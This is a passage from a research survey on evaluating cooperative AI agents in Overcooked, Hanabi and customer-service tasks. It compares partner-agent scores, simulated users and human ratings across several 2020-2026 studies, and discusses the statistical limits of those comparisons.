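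Artificial partners also shape an agent before any comparison begins. Kang and colleagues used scores with artificial partners to choose the size of the penalty and the number of blocked situations for each kitchen. Co-π-tree's training likewise discarded any revision that lowered the score with its artificial practice partner. Using its guesses helped little with artificial partners, so some of the discarded revisions might have helped people.

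The language-model agent ProAgent ranked well in simulation, but its delays kept it out of Zhang and colleagues' live trial. Its rank with people in that trial is therefore unknown, though it would probably have been much lower than in simulation.

Wang and colleagues' ranking and the three studies of new methods included only agents trained by reinforcement learning. Even if clones rank those agents fairly well, they might not correctly rank a group that also includes language-model agents. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often fail by getting stuck in unfamiliar situations, which a clone can expose quite well. Language-model agents with hand-written controllers seldom get stuck that way, and are more likely to be slow or to misread what their partner is doing. A clone can't become impatient or change its habits, so it is poorly suited to detecting either weakness.

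A useful study would test about ten agents, including several that use language models and a few that did badly with clones. Each agent would play in the same kitchens with clones, ZSC-Eval's partners and people. With ten agents, a correlation of 0.6 or higher would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so it would be reasonable evidence, whereas the same correlation among five agents means little. The researchers could also split the human participants into two random halves and compare the halves' rankings. If the halves rank two agents differently, a proxy's failure to match the overall human ranking of those two is little evidence against it.

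### Simulated users outside games

Developers of customer-service agents have a similar problem, because they often test their agents with language models that play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 such simulators bring the same 165 airline and retail tasks to the same agent. The simulators were mostly too cooperative. They were politer than people, gave more information at once and complained less when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was lower than with people when the customer was played by one of four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation, but the researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-playing instructions, not to greater realism. In *Lost in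 Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that played the customer could shift an agent's success rate by about 9 percentage points. Simulation also underestimated the agent on some tasks and overestimated it on others. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Some of the first difference would appear even with a perfect simulator, since an agent can fail a task five times by chance. An error that was the same for every agent would leave their order unchanged, but neither study compared a range of agents, so neither shows whether simulated customers rank them as people do. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set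 of tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

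## What people say about their partners

People's opinions of their partners don't always match the team's scores. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared an agent trained with Other-Play with SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions. Teams scored about equally with both, but people disliked the learned agent. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they found it unpredictable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well.

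That result could mean that people dislike learned agents in general, or only that they disliked this one. The same team later ran a larger study that helps answer the question.

### Eight agents and 241 people

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an agent's play with other programs predicts how people will rate it. The researchers collected publicly available Hanabi agents and had every pair play 125 games. They then chose eight agents to play with people: the rule-based agents SmartBot and HolmesBot, RandomBot (which makes any legal move at random), levels 1, 2 and 4 of off-belief learning, an Other-Play agent, and an agent from Any-Play, a method similar to Fictitious Co-Play.

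Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and then four with another, without knowing which agents they had. The first game with each was practice. Participants earned $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score, up to $30 in total. After each set of four games, they answered questions about the agent on seven-point scales. The researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

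The table shows how each measure correlated with that rating. The last column excludes RandomBot, which played so badly that it could produce a correlation almost by itself.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Team's score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with its own copies | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with separately trained agents of the same kind | Not calculated | 0.23 |
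| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Variety of move-and-reply pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Link between one move and the next | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Context independence | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
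| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Variety of moves is the entropy of the agent's choices,

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of turns on which the agent made move $x$. Hanabi has 20 possible moves with two players, so $H$ runs from 0 for an agent that always does the same thing to about 3 for one that makes every move equally often. The next measure applies the same formula to pairs of moves, one by each player. For this measure, the paper's appendix gives a correlation of 0.32 without RandomBot instead of 0.23.

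The link between one move and the next is their mutual information, or how much knowing one player's move helps predict the partner's reply. The researchers expected people to prefer a moderate amount, so they fitted a curve with a peak instead of a straight line. Context independence is high when an agent consistently uses one move for one feature of the game, whatever else is happening.

### Why the score predicted ratings so weakly

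Excluding RandomBot, the team's score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings ($0.20^2$). Scoring five more points in the game was associated with a rating about one point higher on the 35-point scale.

The rating and the score measure different things. Only one of the six questions is about how well the team would perform. The others are about teamwork, trust, predictability, and whether the player and the agent understood each other. The score also comes from just three games, so it depends heavily on the cards and on the player's own skill, and a player who loses through their own mistake has no reason to rate the agent lower.

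Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's score with other programs predicts people's ratings of it better than its score with people does. This result depends on which agents they include. Without RandomBot, an agent's score with its own copies predicted ratings slightly less well than its score with people. Its score with separately trained agents of the same kind predicted ratings slightly better than its score with people, but that measure covers only the five learned agents.

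The measures from AI-only play also have a limit that the human score doesn't. Each agent has a single value for each measure, while the people who played with that agent gave it many different ratings. Such a measure can explain only the differences between the agents' average ratings, so

$$r^2 \le \frac{\text{variance between the agents' average ratings}}{\text{total variance of the ratings}}.$$

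If differences between agents made up 15% of the total variance, even a perfect measure would have a correlation of only 0.39. A correlation of 0.33 may therefore be close to the best possible.

The measures that seem to correlate best with people's ratings have a more serious problem. Three of the seven agents other than RandomBot come from off-belief learning. Those three had the most varied moves, the most varied move-and-reply pairs, the lowest context independence and the weakest link between consecutive moves, and they also earned some of the highest ratings. Much of the correlation may therefore just reflect that people liked off-belief learning. With so few agents, it is impossible to tell which of its features they liked. The small p-values don't resolve this, because they were calculated as if the ratings were hundreds of separate observations.

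### Moves that look like blunders

In game theory, a move is dominated if another available move gives a better result whatever the other player does. Siu and colleagues looked for two moves that are dominated considering only the current turn. One is discarding a card the agent knows is playable, since playing it would earn a point. The other is playing a card the agent knows is unplayable, which loses a life and gains nothing. A person can recognise either mistake without planning ahead.

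Participants could press a button whenever the agent made a "questionable" move, and they decided what that meant. Of the moves they flagged, 43% of card plays and 13% of discards were dominated. Dominated moves made up about 1% of turns or less in the AI-only games, except for RandomBot's discards, so people seem to have noticed them readily.

It is harder to say how much these moves lower a rating. The researchers estimate that one more dominated discard per hundred turns would lower the teamwork rating by 9 points. But apart from RandomBot, no agent made more than about one such discard in 200 turns, so the estimate extrapolates to twice the range of the data. The researchers also suggest that playing unplayable cards may help explain the low ratings of the Other-Play and Any-Play agents. But those agents played such cards on 1.2% of turns, hardly more than the 1.0% for the popular level-2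 and level-4 off-belief agents.

A move that looks dominated may be part of a good long-term plan. The researchers suggest training agents to avoid such moves, or explaining them to people in advance. Either could increase people's trust, but avoiding the moves might lose points in a game where the plan would have worked.

### Why off-belief agents did well

People rated the off-belief agents higher than Other-Play and Any-Play, and the off-belief agents also scored higher when playing with people. With unrelated programs, however, Other-Play averaged 16.4 points and Any-Play 16.1, compared with 12.5 to 14.8 for the three levels of off-belief learning.

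Artificial partners therefore ranked the agents differently from people, while people's scores and ratings agreed. The choice of artificial partners may partly explain the difference. The pool contained several agents from the same line of research as Other-Play but none that imitate people, because their developers hadn't released them. A different pool could have produced a different order.

Off-belief learning probably also suits inexperienced players, and many participants had never played Hanabi. A beginner can follow level 1's literal hints without knowing any conventions, and people also commonly use the colour-hint convention that higher levels develop.

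The high ratings show that people can like a learned agent at least as much as a rule-based one, although the 2021 study might have suggested otherwise. Participants in the 2025 study gave SmartBot and the Other-Play agent similar teamwork ratings, so the dislike that the team found in 2021 may have been less general than it seemed.

### A person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent

Neither of these studies shows how the agents compare with a human partner. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) included human partners when they tested two new questionnaires in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. Ninety-four students each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. The order varied, but students always played with both agents in the same session.

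One questionnaire asks whether the partner was cooperative, for example by making its goals clear. The other asks about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the player's own. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Question | Human partner | Piers (rule-based) | Rainbow (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the partner cooperative? | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Did we work as a team? | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
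| Did my partner contribute and support me? | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Did I contribute and support my partner? | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

People rated Piers almost as cooperative as the human partner, with a difference of 0.23 standard deviations (p = .021). They rated Rainbow 1.22 standard deviations below Piers. People rated their own contribution about the same with every partner. With Rainbow, those who thought the agent less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher, so self-ratings are a poor guide to how well a team cooperated.

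Rainbow was a weak representative of learned agents, because it had trained only with Piers. *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) found that most agents of this type learn to play well only with partners they meet in training. Attig and colleagues' result therefore shows that people notice a badly prepared agent, but it is little evidence about off-belief learning or other methods designed for play with unfamiliar partners. They also didn't test whether the ratings matched the game scores.

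### Counting who helps whom

A third approach is to examine the recorded actions for signs of cooperation. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, count cases in Overcooked where one player sets up an action and the other completes it. They describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before a player can take it, and its effects. Player $j$'s action at time $t$ and player $i$'s action $k$ steps later form an interdependent pair if

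$$\text{effects}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \text{preconditions}(a_i^{t+k}).$$

For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, which lets the other pick it up. The exchange counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a soup the team delivers, and if the second cook hadn't held it before and doesn't return it unchanged.

The researchers recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with agents trained by four methods from earlier studies. They played in two layouts, Counter Circuit, where either cook can make soup alone, and Forced Coordination, where making soup takes both cooks. The table shows averages per game. "Ignored" is the share of a person's attempts to set up an action for the agent in which the agent didn't complete it.

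| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive pairs | Ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive pairs | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, a team can score well while each cook works alone, or while the person does most of the work and the agent stays out of the way. Teams with COLE made nearly four soups per game, at the usual 20 points each. Those soups take about 11 onions, but the teams had fewer than two constructive pairs. The correlation between score and constructive pairs in this kitchen was only 0.19.

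In Forced Coordination the correlation was 0.81, which Biswas and colleagues take as a sign that score reflects cooperation there. The layout makes a high correlation almost inevitable. Three onions and a dish must cross the counter for every soup, so each soup, worth 20 points, should produce about four constructive pairs. The averages in the table fit that almost exactly, at one pair for every 5 points. In this kitchen, the measure, like the score, mostly reflects how many soups were delivered.

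The figures for ignored attempts to cooperate may include actions that had another purpose, because putting an onion on the counter counts as an attempt even if the person only wanted to free their hands. Even in Forced Coordination, where passing is essential, agents left more than a third of attempts unfinished.

A test with a scripted partner gives clearer evidence. In Counter Circuit, the partner only put onions on the counter, leaving the agent to cook and serve. COLE ignored 89% of these attempts to pass onions, and MEP ignored 76%. HSP and FCP ignored all of them and delivered no soup. These agents had evidently not learned to recognise an obvious offer of help.

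More passing isn't always better. The measure leaves out useful teamwork such as stepping aside or dividing the jobs. When the researchers rewarded agents for constructive pairs in training, the number of pairs rose but the score stayed about the same. The extra passing would be worthwhile if people liked it or it helped agents work with partners who expect it, but the researchers didn't test the retrained agents with people.

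In an earlier, longer version of the paper, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) report the questionnaires that participants filled in after each of 16 one-minute games. In Counter Circuit, participants gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 when asked whether their partner had responded to their attempts to work together. That is significantly above the neutral 3, although the agents ignored most of those attempts. Participants may have counted more kinds of behavior as a response than the researchers did, or they may not have noticed how little the agent was helping.

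### Can researchers trust the ratings?

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) gives good evidence that people's ratings of agents are not mostly noise. It uses a game called Coins, in which each player has a colour and earns a point for any coin, but loses two points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. The players have separate scores, so this isn't a common-payoff game. In the first of three studies, 101 people played with each of four agents three times and rated them after every game. Their ratings of the same agent were fairly consistent, with intraclass correlations of 0.56 to 0.77, where 1 means perfect consistency.

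The ratings also predicted people's choices. In the third study, 301 people each played one game with an agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. Ratings of the agent's warmth and competence explained 24% of the variation in these choices, by a standard approximate measure, while people's scores explained 10%. Part of the ratings' advantage over scores may be specific to Coins, where an agent can be selfish. Warmth may matter less in Overcooked or Hanabi, where a partner can't gain at the other player's expense.

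In the 2025 Hanabi study, agents got similar ratings whether people met them first or second, so order doesn't seem to be a large problem. But the result of a game can affect people's opinions. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), a small study with 21 games, winners gave their team an average of 2.82 for cohesion and everyone else gave 1.94. This difference isn't necessarily a bias, since winning teams may have worked together better.

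Much less is known about how people's opinions of an agent change as the novelty wears off. Participants usually spend a few minutes to an hour with an agent they will never meet again. None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether, after 50 games, people would get used to an agent's strange habits or tire of an agent they first found charming.

Beliefs about AI could also affect ratings. After the games but before the questionnaires, Attig and colleagues told people whether their partner had been a person or a program. Some of the human partner's small lead over Piers could therefore come from the label. The label can't explain why Piers did so much better than Rainbow, because people knew that both were programs. To measure the effect of beliefs directly, researchers would need to give the same agent different labels.

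These biases matter more when people compare a program with a person than when they compare two programs. They would also matter if participants knew that only one of the two agents used a language model, since many people now have strong opinions about language models.

### When to use score and when to use preference

People usually prefer an agent when they score much higher with it than with others. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports a trial in which 66 people played with a new agent, PIP, and with GAMMA and GOAT. PIP averaged 476 points, GOAT 370 and GAMMA 356, and 48 people chose PIP as their favourite. Scores and ratings also broadly agreed in Wang and colleagues' ZSC-Eval trial.

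Smaller differences in score predict people's ratings less reliably. TALENTS outscored both other agents in its live trial, but *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports that people rated it significantly higher on trust and fluency than only one of them. In the second kitchen of the DPT-Agent trial, people preferred the version without the intention module, although it scored slightly lower.

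Score is the better criterion when the result matters more than the experience, especially if it affects people outside the team. It also guards against agents that seem helpful but contribute little, provided the task needs both players. But a score still depends on judgement, because someone has to decide what earns points. In the Hanabi games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, people with AI partners averaged 7.2 points under strict scoring, against 10.7 for pairs of rule-based agents. Under partial scoring the disadvantage disappeared, with averages of 12.1 and 11.7.

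Preference is a better criterion than score when the leading agents score about the same, or when people can stop using an agent, since a slightly higher score doesn't help someone who has turned the agent off. The best way to measure preference is to let people choose a partner for another game, as McKee and colleagues did, because a choice with consequences is more informative than a questionnaire answer, which may only be polite.

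Whether a language-model or a reinforcement-learning agent is judged the better partner could depend on whether the comparison uses scores or people's opinions of the agent. In Zhang and colleagues' trial of mutual theory of mind, the intention module made people feel better understood but did not clearly raise the score. That feeling could be a good reason to choose the agent as a partner for many more games.
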